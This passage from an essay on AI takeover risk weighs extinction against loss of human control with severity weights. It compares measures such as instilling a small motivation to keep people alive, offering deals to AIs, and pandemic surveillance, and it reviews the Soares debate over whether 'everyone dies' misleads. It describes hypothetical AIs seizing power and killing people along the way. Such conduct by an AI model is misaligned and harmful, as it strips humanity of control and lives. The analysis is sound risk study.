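The takeover is worse if W + 4L is more than 0.35. If L is zero, extinction only has to be more than 35% worse than the deaths alone. If W is zero, losing control only has to be as bad as the deaths of about 9% of humanity. The person who would give up two of their remaining 40 years to live in a world run by humans has an L of at most 0.05, so they should still rank the disaster first unless their W is above 0.15.

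The threshold for Programme Y is higher. Halving the chance of the disaster would avert 3% of humanity's deaths, and Y beats that only if W exceeds 0.85. Someone could therefore consistently rank preventing takeover first, preventing the disaster second, and making takeover more survivable third.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about both nuclear and AI risk, divides real risks in much the same way. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as for a health charity, to judge measures that protect neutral developing countries from nuclear winter. He thinks concern for future generations favours focusing on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks.

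But Shulman also argues that the survivors of a nuclear war might not recover and carry on as before. A war that destroyed Russia and the NATO countries could wreck international cooperation, release secret stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship to build the first AGI. The disaster would then bring its own risks of extinction and lost control. If a quarter of such disasters eventually led to a permanent loss of control, the takeover would be worse if W + 3L exceeded 0.35, a condition that is slightly harder to meet but still easy. Shulman says that exceptionally effective ways to prevent nuclear war could be among the best options for both present and future people, but that such opportunities are extremely scarce.

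### Making a takeover less deadly

No real measure is as effective as Programme Y. In the reconstruction of Greenblatt's estimate, guaranteeing that AIs have a small motivation to keep people alive lowers the chance of extinction given takeover from 22% to 16%. Even eliminating the risk that industrial expansion causes extinction would leave the chance at about 9%, since AIs could still kill everyone to win power or because they wanted people dead. Lowering it to 5% would require progress on several causes of extinction at once.

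Developers could try to instill the small motivation by training AI systems to respect the wishes of whoever already exists. They could also try to make AIs patient, since an impatient AI might care about people and still refuse to wait a month for them. If this worked perfectly, it would save as many lives as cutting the chance of takeover from 10% to 8.75%. Nobody knows how to check whether such a slight preference would last as an AI became far more capable. A clumsy attempt might also give an AI strange preferences about people, and some of the worst fates for survivors would come from an AI that cares about humans in the wrong way.

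We could also offer AIs a deal. If an AI gives itself a 5% chance of taking over the world, and its satisfaction is proportional to the resources it controls, it should accept any reliable offer of more than 5% of the world's resources. If the takeover would take five years and the AI values resources half as much for each year it has to wait, the same chance is worth only as much as about 0.16% of those resources today. This is why Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to be more willing to make deals. Deals could therefore be most useful with the AIs for which a small motivation is least likely to work.

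A successful deal of this kind prevents a takeover, so it resembles X more than Y. A deal in which the AI promises to spare people if it takes over would be more like Y, but humans could not enforce it after a takeover and would have to rely on the AI to keep its word.

More conventional measures protect against particular weapons. Better pandemic surveillance and smaller nuclear arsenals, both of which Vermeer recommends, could reduce the number of people an AI kills on its way to power. Similarly, according to Greenblatt's notes, people could reduce the death tolls of failed takeovers even without preventing takeover in the long run. These measures would also help against terrorists and natural diseases, and they might lower the chance of takeover by depriving AIs of a threat they could make.

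The severity weights also affect the choice among these measures. If the struggle for power killed nobody, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall by about 16 percentage points and the chance of extinction by about 4. If the AI were certain to have a small motivation to keep people alive, each would fall by about 6 points. If both were equally achievable, someone who counts only deaths should work on making the struggle less deadly, and someone with a W above roughly 5 should work on the AI's motivation.

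### Is this a form of giving up?

One commenter on Soares's essay complained that arguments about aliens who might pay for human survival "reek" of giving up. They compared relying on such aliens to a Hail Mary, a desperate last attempt whose success would barely depend on anything people do now.

That is a good objection to treating alien generosity as a plan. If aliens will trade with an AI to keep people alive whatever humans do, this lowers the death share but gives nobody anything to work on. Greenblatt, whose estimates depend partly on trade of this kind, also said in 2023 that it would be "totally insane to depend on this". The objection doesn't apply to pandemic surveillance or to training AIs to care about people, because their success depends a great deal on what people do, and working on them doesn't mean giving up on preventing a takeover.

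Programme Y could still make governments less careful about preventing a takeover. If it reassured them so much that they accepted a 13.4% chance of takeover instead of 10%, expected deaths would be as high as before. The chance of extinction would fall from 2.5% to 0.7%, but humans would be more likely to lose control. Someone who puts control first therefore has reason to worry about any programme that makes takeover seem tolerable, even if the programme works as its supporters say it will.

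### Does "everyone dies" mislead?

If a takeover would probably leave survivors, telling the public that everyone will die could be misleading. A commenter made this argument to Soares in 2023, saying that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If that was false, the commenter argued, it would be deceptive and would frighten people into supporting what Soares and Yudkowsky wanted for other reasons. The commenter compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone.

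Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. His essay was only about why an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clearer. He said he hadn't thought deeply about the alternatives to extinction because he was mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful. As far as he could tell, though, every plausible way for humanity to continue involved something he would count as death.

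He accepted that exotic outcomes were possible, such as aliens restoring people from stored copies, but saw no need to mention them in every warning. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that they would change their minds on reflection.

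The commenter accepted the clarification but still disagreed about the facts. The commenter said survivors wouldn't have to be confined to the Solar System or to primitive technology, because AIs could avoid both while giving up little.

Soares's answer deals with the charge of dishonesty, since he was saying what he believed. The comparison with an afterlife is less convincing, because Greenblatt expects at least some people to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers, and someone living in a shelter is alive in that sense. Soares also hadn't thought much about survival, since it mattered little to his own priorities. That is awkward because, by the commenter's account, survival is the part of the forecast that matters most to his audience.

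Yudkowsky and Soares give a more practical defence in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think unlikely scenarios shouldn't distract from the most likely one, and compare debating them to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic. They mean "everyone dies" as an urgent warning, which is reasonable, but readers can also take it as a forecast. One reader of the 2023 discussion was surprised that so many people there expected survivors. The reader had assumed people generally thought that if AI were misaligned, by far the most likely result was that everyone would die, and came away confused about what p(doom) meant.

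The exaggeration, if it is one, probably isn't necessary to get people's attention, since a warning of billions of deaths seems alarming enough. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, describes a "tsunami of media attention" after several Anthropic employees said that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport himself doesn't believe that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence.

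Saying only that half of humanity would die has the opposite fault, because listeners may assume the other half would be fine. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view could instead say that a takeover might kill billions of people, perhaps everyone, and that any survivors would have no say in what happened next. That is longer than "everyone dies", but it includes the loss of control, which Soares considers the more important part.
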